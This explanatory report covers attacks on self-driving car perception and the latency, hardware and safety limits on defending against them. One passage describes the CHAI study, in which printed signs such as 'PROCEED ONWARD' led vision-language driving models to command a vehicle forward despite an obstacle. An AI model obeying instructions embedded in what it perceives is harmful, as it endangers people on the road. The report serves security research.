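# Defending self-driving car perception against attacks in real time: latency, hardware cost and safety assurance

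## How does a self-driving car perceive the road, and how can its perception be attacked?

A self-driving car's computer uses sensor data to steer, accelerate and brake. Perception is the part of the driving system that turns this data into a list of objects with their positions and movements. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks, describes the usual design, in which perception passes its list to a planning module, the planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planning module chooses a path as though the road were clear.

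A self-driving car gets most of its data about the road from cameras, LiDAR and radar. Cameras are cheap and capture the fine detail needed to read signs, lane markings and traffic lights, but they perform badly in low light. LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and builds a cloud of points with precise distances. Radar uses radio waves, works in fog and rain, and measures speed directly, but its resolution is low. Neural networks do most of the recognition, and an attacker can design an input that makes them fail on a scene no human driver would misread.

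### From camera frame to braking decision

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car, the forward camera's light sensor captures a frame as raw readings. The camera's image signal processor, a chain of hardware and software stages, turns these readings into a picture. Software then resizes the picture to a set size, such as 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to the detector, a neural network that draws labelled boxes around the objects in that one frame.

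The amount of computation the detector does depends on the size of the image and the design of the network, and hardly at all on what the image shows, so an empty road takes about as long to process as a crowded crossing. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TrackFlood* on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles. They altered images to fill the output with false objects, and the running time of three recent detectors stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal.

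The network outputs far more candidate boxes than are needed. A common type of detector scores 8,400 candidate positions in every frame and gives each a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Candidates below a confidence threshold, 0.25 in most of the experiments by Gu and colleagues, are discarded in a single pass through the list, which takes very little computation. Several overlapping boxes may still remain around the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes for the same object. It keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap with it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box left.

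In the worst case, NMS compares every box with every other, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes (*SlowPerception*, 2024). In that case, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes require 499,500.

Some newer detectors do without NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes one trained to produce a single box per object, with at most 300 detections per image. The same model keeps a second output that still needs NMS, for users who want the highest accuracy and can accept the extra time. Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the result that depends on it. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the model, describes the new design's latency as constant however many objects appear. This is true of the detector but not of the car as a whole, because of the processing that follows detection.

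A single frame doesn't show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still, and the planner needs that information. The tracker is the software that provides it, by linking detections across frames into persistent objects called tracks. For each new frame, it predicts where every existing track should be, using a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method that here assumes constant velocity. It then scores how well each track fits each detection and picks the best overall pairing. With T tracks and D detections, there are T × D scores to compute, and the pairing can take time proportional to the cube of the larger number. Finally, the tracker updates the matched tracks and opens new ones for the unmatched detections.

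*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two rules that most trackers share. A new detection becomes a confirmed track only after it has appeared in a certain number of consecutive frames. A track whose object is no longer detected stays in memory for a while, in case the object reappears, as a pedestrian might from behind a parked van. Gu and colleagues kept such tracks for 30 frames, which is one second at 30 frames per second. These rules make perception harder to fool, because an error that lasts one frame usually neither creates nor removes an object. However, they also let false tracks accumulate in memory, so false tracks created in one frame can add processing time in later frames.

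The sensors deliver data at different rates. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames per second for cameras, 10 to 20 for LiDAR and 10 to 30 for radar. Fusion merges this data. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before recognition, which requires exact calibration and a lot of computation. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches them, for example when a LiDAR box, projected into the camera image, overlaps a camera box. Both may require the software to align timestamps and buffer data, which adds delay. LiDAR processing time also varies because the number of points changes with traffic and weather.

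*ADPerf* (2025) measured such delays in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Apollo's latency rose with the number of detections. In simulated random scenarios, Autoware's detection pipeline took 128.1 milliseconds on average, which allows about 7.8 frames per second. In those scenarios, 6.8% of the LiDAR frames went unprocessed.

At the end of the chain, a prediction module estimates where the pedestrian is heading and the planner decides to brake. *COLA* (2023) found that both steps slow down in heavier traffic in Apollo because they have more obstacles to process. An engineer can therefore measure in advance how long a frame takes to process up to the detector's raw output, but from NMS onward the time depends on how many objects are, or appear to be, in the scene. The result also has a deadline, the latest time at which it is still useful for safe driving.

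### Wrong results and late results

An integrity attack makes perception give a wrong result. Khan and colleagues distinguish several aims: hiding a real object, inventing a false one, getting an object misclassified (as a specific wrong class or as any wrong class), and shifting an object's bounding box so that the tracker puts it in the wrong place. The danger depends on the aim. Hiding a pedestrian can lead directly to a collision, while inventing a car ahead can cause hard braking that endangers drivers behind.

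A latency attack delays perception's output, so the car may detect a pedestrian correctly but still brake too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, identifies weak points in non-maximum suppression (NMS), the tracker's stored state, and sensor preprocessing and fusion, whose running times depend on their input. Latency attacks usually cause detection errors too, because the most common way to slow perception is to flood it with phantom boxes, which mark objects that aren't there.

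Researchers often report results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked frames or trials in which the attack achieves its aim. This rate means little unless the aim is also stated. If an attack makes the detector miss a stop sign in every second frame, the success rate per frame is 50%. But if the car's tracker bridges gaps of up to a second, the missed detections may not affect the driving at all.

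### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

Many of the attackers studied can change only the scene around the car, for example by putting up a sign, sticking something on a parked car or pointing a light from the pavement. Others can tamper with the sensor itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) considers an attacker who places a scratched glass cover over a camera. Some studies instead alter the data directly. Gu and colleagues changed each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a human to notice. An attacker at the roadside can't control a passing car's pixels that precisely, so these experiments measure the software's fragility more than the car's exposure to attack. They can still isolate the cause of a problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) disturbs either the camera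 or the radar and keeps the other clean, to find out how damage to one sensor spreads through fusion.

Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the network's weights. A grey-box attacker knows only part of it, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, or develop the attack on a similar model, in which case it may also work on the target. In the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly assume white-box knowledge.

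Outsiders can attack LiDAR. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR, models a roadside attacker who needs to know only the sensor's scan pattern, which is public. The attacker's laser falsifies the measurement before any model receives it.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters just as much. An attacker who knows that a car blurs its images to remove hostile patterns can look for a pattern that survives blurring. An attack designed to defeat a specific defence is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are the fair test of a defence because a determined attacker can buy the car and study it. Stopping attacks that were designed without considering the defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

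### How a patch survives distance and lighting

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern optimised to make a model miss or misread an object. Optimised patterns can cause much larger errors than random noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this on OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, whose model estimates the distance to the car ahead. They altered the image area showing that car in recorded driving videos. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while the strongest optimised pattern shifted it by 34.45 metres.

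To make such a pattern, an attacker adjusts it in many small steps to increase the network's errors, much as training adjusts the network itself to reduce them. A pattern found for one photograph tends to fail on the next, because the car has moved, the light has changed and the printer has shifted the colours. The attacker therefore simulates the pattern at different distances and angles and in different light, and looks for the version that works best on average. Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation. To be physically possible, the pattern must also stay on the surface of the chosen object and avoid colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

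*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) cites stop signs made this way that a detector consistently mistook for other objects in the physical world. Distance still limits these attacks. In the OpenPilot videos, the error fell from 34 metres to about 8 once the leading car was more than 20 metres away, probably because the altered area filled less of the picture.

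### From stickers on signs to written commands

Printed patterns are the oldest and cheapest attack method in this group, and they have become harder to spot. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from a detector, and retroreflective patches on traffic signs that are inconspicuous by day and take effect at night when lit by the self-driving car's headlights. In another experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) presents posters that resemble the road surface and cause camera-based detectors to detect objects that do not exist.

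Gupta and Passerone describe these as tests of a detector or classifier on physical objects, with no car acting on the output. Khan and colleagues count only 15 papers out of 48 with any real-world testing. *Beyond Crash* (2026), however, tests a hostile pattern against a driving agent in the physical world, using a small model vehicle called a Donkey Car.

To mislead LiDAR, an attacker has to change the points it measures, either with a solid object or with laser pulses synchronised with the sensor's own. Gupta and Passerone cite an experiment with 3D-printed polyhedra that detection models misclassified as vehicles. *ATLAS* works in simulation but builds on earlier demonstrations that laser spoofing can inject thousands of false points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object. It also covers removal attacks, which hide real objects from the sensor. The equipment required makes LiDAR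 attacks harder to carry out. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* mentions laser diodes, photodiodes and industrial-grade 3D printers.

Adding a second sensor is the obvious defence, and several studies recommend fusion, which combines data from multiple sensors, without testing it. Khan and colleagues therefore tried to place the same phantom pedestrian in camera and LiDAR data at once by editing recorded data. They list the factors this leaves out, including the timing of the laser pulses, the scattering of the beam and the infrared filters on car cameras. Their result concerns the logic of fusion and doesn't establish whether anyone could produce both signals on a street.

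**Striped patterns.** A stereo camera estimates distance from two views taken side by side. The software matches each point in the left picture to the same point in the right one and measures the sideways shift between them, called the disparity d. The depth is Z = f·b/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the lenses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that several places in a repetitive pattern look identical, so the software can match the wrong one. For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 6 pixels. A matching error of 2 pixels would change the estimate to 30 metres or 15 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

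*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) shows that an attacker can control the error in a stereo camera's depth estimates. The paper traces this error to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. The attack uses simple repeating patterns and needs no machine learning. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The paper also tests the attack on matching algorithms, neural networks and a model that fuses stereo with LiDAR.

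According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers tested this attack with a real vehicle at a closed test facility, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. Half a second of the pattern could trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The evidence for speeds up to 40 km/h comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the error can also arise without an attacker, and that an object such as a striped fence could cause it.

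*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* achieves a similar effect by tampering with the sensor. A scratched cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera produced a dense false surface much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean. The test used a fixed scene and no car.

**Pulsed light.** Many cameras take several exposures of the same scene, short ones for the bright parts and long ones for the dark parts, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range picture. The merging assumes that the light stays constant between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with a flashing lamp. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or washed out. The attacker needs a line of sight and a powerful enough lamp, but doesn't need to know the camera's exact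 timing or the perception model.

The researchers tested this on a parked car running OpenPilot on comma.ai's comma 3X device, with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead. Normally the display showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it. When the lamp flashed, the display showed neither. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of the frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, amid glare. The researchers did not observe what OpenPilot detected internally. Their simulations also suggest that the attack works only in narrow conditions. By day the effect stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings, and it dropped sharply beyond 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers the 3 metres used in the parked test in about a fifth of a second.

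Written signs can mislead some experimental driving systems that use a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes pictures and text and answers in text. DriveLM, for example, asks such a model a series of questions about six camera pictures to choose a driving action. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems of this kind with signs in plain words, which the model may read and treat as instructions. The wording alone was not always enough. A "Proceed" sign failed in one colour scheme and worked in another, so the attack optimised wording and appearance together. It assumes a black-box attacker who can query the model and knows the task and instructions the model has received.

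In tests on still images from DriveLM, the signs succeeded in 81.8% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model long superseded by late 2026. On images not used in the optimisation, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The second model, InternVL, chose the attacker's action in 51.3% of the new images, but it also did so in 33.1% of them without a sign, so the attack had a much smaller effect.

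Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot vehicle that had an obstacle ahead. GPT-4o ordered the vehicle to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One of its answers mentioned the risk of a collision but then treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as an indication that it was safe to go. The experiment did not use a full-size car. Unlike the other attacks, this one can produce a wrong command even when the model recognises every object in the picture correctly.

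### One budget for perception and defence

Countermeasures exist for several of these attacks, but they can add delay. The defence that Domeke and colleagues built against pulsed light compares the brightness of three exposures with expected values and drops a suspicious one before the merge. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time, with no false alarms on clean ones, and cut the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. It also added 108.85 milliseconds per picture, while a camera at 30 frames per second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels a metre and a half during the check.

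The prototype is unoptimised Python, and a version in the camera's hardware would surely be faster. But the test covered only corruption of the long exposure, and the filter rejects at most one exposure per picture. An attacker who knew this would try to corrupt two, and a filter that could handle that would probably need more computation. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* also reports that its countermeasures added considerable processing, and that they reduced the false depth without removing it.

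A defence has to run on the same computer as the detector, the tracker and fusion. Autoware's figures suggest that this computer may have little spare computing time, since it lost 6.8% of its LiDAR frames even without a defence. A manufacturer can give the defence some of the time that perception now uses, run it on fewer frames, or pay for a larger chip and the power and cooling it needs. If the defence delays the perception result past its deadline, the car brakes late, as it would under a latency attack.

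## How quickly must perception deliver its result?

The deadline for perception follows from the distance the car needs to stop. While the computer is still working out that there is something to brake for, the car keeps moving at full speed. Let v be its speed and t the total delay, from the moment an object becomes visible to the moment the brakes take hold. The car covers v·t before it starts to slow, and braking at a constant deceleration a takes a further v²/(2a). Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, use the same sum:

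stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

If the object first becomes visible at a distance D, the car stops in time only if this sum is no larger than D. The longest tolerable delay is therefore:

t = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) on a town street, the car must start braking within 0.29 seconds to stop in time. On a dry road it can brake at about 7 m/s², so stopping takes 8.8 metres and leaves only 3.2 metres to travel before braking. At 100 km/h on a motorway, stopping takes 55 metres, so if a stationary car comes into view at 80 metres, the driving system has 0.90 seconds before it must brake. The faster car has about three times as long because it sees the obstacle from much farther away.

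If rain limits braking to 5 m/s², the motorway budget shrinks to 0.10 seconds. In the town example, braking alone then takes 12.3 metres, so no computer would be fast enough and the car should have been driving more slowly.

An extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h and 2.8 metres at 100 km/h. On a dry road, a car that would have stopped just short of the obstacle now hits it at about 14 km/h in town and 22 km/h on the motorway. In both dry-road examples, a car going 2 km/h slower can react 100 milliseconds later and still stop in time. A manufacturer could therefore compensate for a slow defence by lowering the car's speed, but only if it can predict the delay.

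### What the delay consists of

The total delay t includes the camera's exposure, the transfer of the picture to the computer, perception, planning, and the time the brakes or steering need to respond. Published latency figures usually cover only the computation. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which timed a model for guiding drones, lists exposure, sensor transport, flight-controller scheduling and actuator response as parts of the reaction time that its benchmark leaves out, and a car has equivalent delays.

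Mechanical delay can be the largest part of the total delay. *DrivingBench* (2026), in which general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla, found that the steering wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to reach 90% of a requested change while the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from rest. Brakes respond much faster. If they need 150 milliseconds to build up pressure, and exposure, transfer and planning together need 60, about 80 of the 290 milliseconds in the town example remain for perception and all its defences.

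The car also has to wait for the next frame. A pedestrian who appears just after the camera takes a picture stays unseen for up to 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and up to 100 milliseconds at 10 frames per second.

### Frame rate and latency

Frame rate is the number of results per second, while latency is the age of each result when it arrives. A system can have both a high frame rate and a high latency because a computer can work on several frames at once, like an assembly line. Three processing stages of 33 milliseconds each can deliver 30 results per second, although each result is about 100 milliseconds old. If an engineer adds a defence as a fourth stage of the same length, the frame rate stays at 30 but the latency rises to about 133 milliseconds. A defended system that still runs at 30 frames per second may therefore react later than it did without the defence.

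The tracker adds to the delay because it confirms an object only after several consecutive detections. If T is the time between frames, L the latency and n the number of detections required, the tracker can confirm an object no earlier than (n − 1)·T + L after the first frame that shows it. With three detections, 30 frames per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds, this minimum is 167 milliseconds.

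The effect is worse on a computer that finishes each frame before it starts the next, because T then equals L and the delay becomes n·L. If confirmation takes three frames, a defence that adds 30 milliseconds per frame delays it by 90 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels one metre. An attack that hides the object in just one of the three frames can restart the count.

### Where the 100-millisecond figure comes from

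Many papers use a fixed deadline of 100 milliseconds. An influential source is *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), in which Lin, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the performance requirement for autonomous driving systems was still largely undefined and that US policy gave no specifics. They therefore reasoned from human drivers, who take about 600 milliseconds to react to an interruption they half expect and 850 to an unexpected one. The fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds. They concluded that an autonomous system should react faster than a human, so it should process a traffic situation within 100 milliseconds and do so at least once every 100 milliseconds.

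The support for this is thin. Lin and colleagues cite two sources for the fastest human action, a 1985 article on human-computer interaction and a 1996 study of the speed of human vision, and neither is about driving. They add that the figure agrees with an industry standard from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and with the design of an open-source car from Udacity, an online teaching company. Their reference for the Mobileye standard is a workshop paper on reinforcement learning. Their derivation doesn't take speed, braking distance or visibility into account. They also compare a complete human action with computing time alone, which leaves no time for the camera or the brakes.

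The figure is a reasonable engineering target, but the stopping-distance formula shows it can be too strict or too lenient. The car could take nine times as long on the dry motorway above, while on the wet one the whole reaction, brakes included, would have to fit into 100 milliseconds.

More recent work often gives a range. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) give the usual budget per frame as 33 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the workload and the system's design. These are the intervals between frames at 30 and 10 frames per second, so they describe how fast a computer must be to keep up with its camera. On their test computer, a Jetson AGX Orin, the pipeline took longer than 33 milliseconds even without an attack, so they counted deadline misses against 50 milliseconds, which the device could meet. That is a sensible way to measure an attack's effect on a given computer,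 but meeting a threshold chosen to suit the hardware doesn't show that a car would stop in time. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also gives 50 milliseconds, as an upper limit for safety-critical use, and reports that such models did not yet meet it.

A car's automation level doesn't determine how fast its perception must be either. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0 to 5 according to which driving tasks the system takes over from the human and under what conditions. The levels don't set a latency limit. One attack study, Groundswell, nevertheless adopted a budget of 30 milliseconds for levels 4 and 5. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* objects that acceptable latency depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system design and control policy. For example, a level 4 shuttle at 20 km/h would have 1.8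 seconds to react to the pedestrian 12 metres away, six times as long as the car at 40 km/h.

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the deadline. Groundswell's strongest version raised latency from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, which exceeds a 30-millisecond deadline but is well within a 100-millisecond one.

### Deadlines that change with speed and scene

Some researchers let the deadline vary during the drive. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets a deadline for the whole process from sensor to actuator, and recalculates it from the car's speed whenever new sensor data arrives. Rescheduling every program for each small change of speed would be impractical, so the method divides the possible deadlines into a few ranges, six in one example, and guarantees the shortest deadline in each range. As a first step,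 the work bases the deadline on speed alone.

*HetSched* (2022) also accounts for how critical each task is and how congested the surroundings are, for example how many pedestrian crossings the car passes in a given time. It defines the car's maximum safe speed in those surroundings as the highest speed at which the computer can meet every critical deadline. If the same rule were applied to defences, a slower defence would lower the car's maximum safe speed on a busy street.

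Weng and Yun tested how delay affects driving in the CARLA simulator, using a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most about 8% of its routes and collided in at least 83% of runs.

The stopping-distance formula predicts no such cliff, since each extra millisecond adds the same distance. But a car also steers continuously, and Weng and Yun point out that corrections based on old images make the control loop less stable. The cliff's location is less certain than its existence, because each configuration had only 12 runs and all the networks were variants of one model. In the runs with delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match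 the delay, so the result mixes the effects of latency and frame rate.

The same study shows how a system can use more processing time only where the scene requires it. At reduced image resolution, the car ran more red lights but left its lane only slightly more often, because traffic lights are small in the picture and lane markings are not. Weng and Yun therefore switched to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light and switched back once the car was 15 metres away. In one of two latency settings, this reduced red-light violations from 42 with permanently reduced resolution to 15, without any collisions. The system needed to know where the lights were, which a car could get from a map. A defence could similarly run its slower checks where the car has time for them, though attacks may occur in other places.

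### Why averages mislead

Every frame has a deadline, and average latency doesn't show how many frames miss it. Engineers therefore look at tail latency, usually P99, the latency that only 1% of frames exceed. Even P99 is a weak guarantee for a car, because a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108,000 pictures an hour, and 1,080 of them can exceed it. Lin and colleagues recommended going as far as the 99.99th percentile or the worst case. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark for car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile, which still allows 108 late frames an hour. A higher percentile would need more measurements, and the benchmark's designers wanted a run to take about a day rather than weeks.

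How the late frames are spread also matters. A tracker can bridge 30 late frames scattered over an hour, but 30 in a row leave the car without fresh results for a second. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* therefore recommends reporting the longest run of missed deadlines. It also recommends reporting slack, the time left between when a result is completed and its deadline.

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) shows that median latency can fall while mean latency rises. It coordinates driving models so that they skip the computationally heavy network on most steps and call a language model only occasionally. With one model, AutoMoT, median latency fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 and the slowest tenth of steps became even slower. An on-demand defence, which runs a heavy computation only after a quick check raises an alarm, would produce a similar pattern, because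 its median added latency could be close to zero while results for the most important frames arrive late.

Latency percentiles describe only the traffic conditions in which they were measured, and an attacker can choose a different input. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues measured a P99 of 41.4 milliseconds in normal operation and 190.9 milliseconds under attack, on the same computer with the same software. A stricter measure is the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take on given hardware. Measurements alone cannot establish it, because an untested input may be slower. Engineers have to prove a limit, for example by capping the number of boxes that enter a processing step. Even a fixed number of operations can take varying amounts of time, depending on what is in the chip's fast memory and which other programs are using the connection to main memory.

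Other programs on the car's computer can slow perception considerably. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models on the computer of a real, parked vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. With the car's normal services running, the models were 3% to 51% slower than when each ran alone. With display tools and extra cameras also switched on, median latency rose from 598 to 980 milliseconds for DriveVLA-W0 and from 1,207 to 2,657 milliseconds for WAM-Flow. The display tools caused most of this slowdown. Timing a defence alone on a laboratory computer is therefore a poor way to predict its latency in the car, and it does not measure how much the defence slows the detector.

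A scheduler can limit this interference by reserving parts of the chip. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) applies this approach to driving programs that share a chip with the displays and other cockpit functions, under deadlines of 80 to 100 milliseconds. A steady latency of 80 milliseconds is more useful for a car than one that is usually 30 and occasionally 130. The paper's scheduler, ADS-Tile, holds back computing capacity for critical tasks instead of trying to finish each task as early as possible. It kept P99 latency close to the value measured without any disturbance.

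### Driving models that reason in language

Vision-language-action models, a newer type of system, have the tightest latency budgets. Such a model takes in camera images, may write a short explanation of the scene, and outputs a path for the car. One network handles perception and planning, so its latency covers both. The explanation is slow to produce because the model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model needed 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, 70 of them for 40 tokens of reasoning. The paper says this meets the typical requirement of 100 milliseconds, and reports that the model drove a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention.

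Other groups measured much longer times. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 704 milliseconds for the released version of the same model, on what appears to be the same type of card. Differences in model size and software could account for the gap. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing the input alone took about 250 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The 99-millisecond breakdown has no separate entry for this step.

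Li and colleagues then made the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, almost five times faster. Three of every four images the model processes at each step are repeats from earlier steps, so they stored the earlier results and computed only the new frame. They also used a small helper network to draft several tokens of the explanation at once. In *AUGUstus*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the carmaker XPeng, present a model that learns to write explanations during training but skips them on the road. A 166-token explanation would take about 4.5 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 50 metres.

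| Model | Hardware | Latency | Left of 100 ms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, with reasoning | Workstation card | 99 ms | 1 ms | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Alpamayo-R1 baseline, no reasoning | Workstation card | 29 ms | 71 ms | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Alpamayo 1.5, original | Workstation card | 717 ms | None | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | Workstation card | 151 ms | None | Li and colleagues |
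| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | Jetson Thor, an embedded computer | 944 ms | None | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Real vehicle, normal services running | 2,014 ms (median) | None | *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* |
| AUGUstus, explanation switched off | Real vehicle | 83 ms | 17 ms | Ye and colleagues |

On the real vehicle, Alpamayo 1.5 took more than twice as long as a surprised human driver takes to react. General-purpose models are even slower. In *DrivingBench*, OpenAI's Astra needed a median of 4.9 seconds between its previous action and a new motion command, and Anthropic's Fable needed 22.2 seconds. The car typically moved about 4 metres between taking the camera image and accepting Astra's command.

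*TuringPAI* (2026) reports that XPeng's production-oriented VLA 2.0 Lite model produces 12 paths per second on a single Orin-X, an automotive chip. This frame rate doesn't show how old the camera picture is when the car acts on it. The paper's latency measurements don't show this either, because they cover the vision and language parts of the network but leave out image preparation, data transfers and the part that computes the path.

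A manufacturer could make room for a defence by switching off Alpamayo-R1's reasoning, which would save 70 milliseconds. But the reasoning may be worth the time, because in the paper's simulated test drives the model that reasoned left the road in 11% of cases and the version without reasoning in 17%. AUGUstus keeps some of the benefit of reasoning through its training and leaves 17 of the 100 milliseconds. If the 100 milliseconds are meant to cover the whole reaction, exposure, transfer and braking also have to fit into those 17. The prototype filter against pulsed light would alone take longer than the entire budget. A defence that runs alongside the model would add less delay, if the chip has spare capacity.

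## What does the computer in the car cost, and how much of it can a defence use?

Driving computers range in price from about $50 in ordinary cars to probably thousands of dollars in robotaxis, so a defence that suits a robotaxi may be too expensive for an ordinary car. At the low end, Mobileye (2026), which builds driver-assistance systems around its own EyeQ chips, reports shipping 10.0 million systems in the second quarter of 2026 at an average price of $48.50. A defence that needed a chip costing $10 more would raise that price by about a fifth.

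Makers of more powerful computers rarely publish prices. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*, the robot version of NVIDIA's Thor chip, the Jetson T5000 module, costs $2,999, while the price of the automotive developer kit is available only on request. The Chinese carmaker NIO used four of NVIDIA's older Orin chips in each car before it designed its own chip, the NX9031. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the change saves about RMB 10,000 (roughly $1,400) per car, so the four Orin chips and the parts around them must have cost at least that much. NIO also had to pay to develop the new chip, which makes sense only for a company that sells many cars.

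Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, also uses four Orin chips per car. It says its driving computer costs 80% less than the previous generation's, according to The Robot Report. It expects a complete 2027 robotaxi to cost less than RMB 230,000, according to index.vn. Spending an extra RMB 2,500 on computing, a quarter of NIO's saving, would add about 1% to the cost of such a car.

### Peak speed and useful speed

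Manufacturers advertise computing power in TOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second, usually on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists 254 TOPS for Orin and 1,000 for Thor. The electric carmaker Rivian has announced its own chip with 1,600 TOPS, according to Fortune (2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, calculates about 122 TOPS for each of the two chips in Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, also called AI4. Pony.ai's four Orin chips total 1,016 TOPS, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils Gen-7 Robotaxi at 2025 Hong Kong Auto Expo*.

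| Computer | Peak TOPS (8-bit) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Orin | 254 | Not given | 205 GB/s | Not given | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor | 1,000 | 64 GB (developer kit) | 273 GB/s | 350 W (developer kit) | NVIDIA |
| Jetson T5000, Thor for robots | 1,035 (sparse) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | NVIDIA, TechRepublic |
| Tesla Hardware 4 | 2 × 122 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s per chip | 160 W (label) | SemiAnalysis |
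| Rivian RAP1 | 1,600 (sparse) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Fortune |

Peak figures are a poor guide to how fast a perception network runs. Some of them apply only to sparse networks, in which engineers have set many weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. The sparse figure is twice the dense one, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics* points out, so an ordinary network can reach at most half of it. DRIVE Thor's 1,000 TOPS is probably a sparse figure too, because it is so close to the Jetson version's sparse figure.

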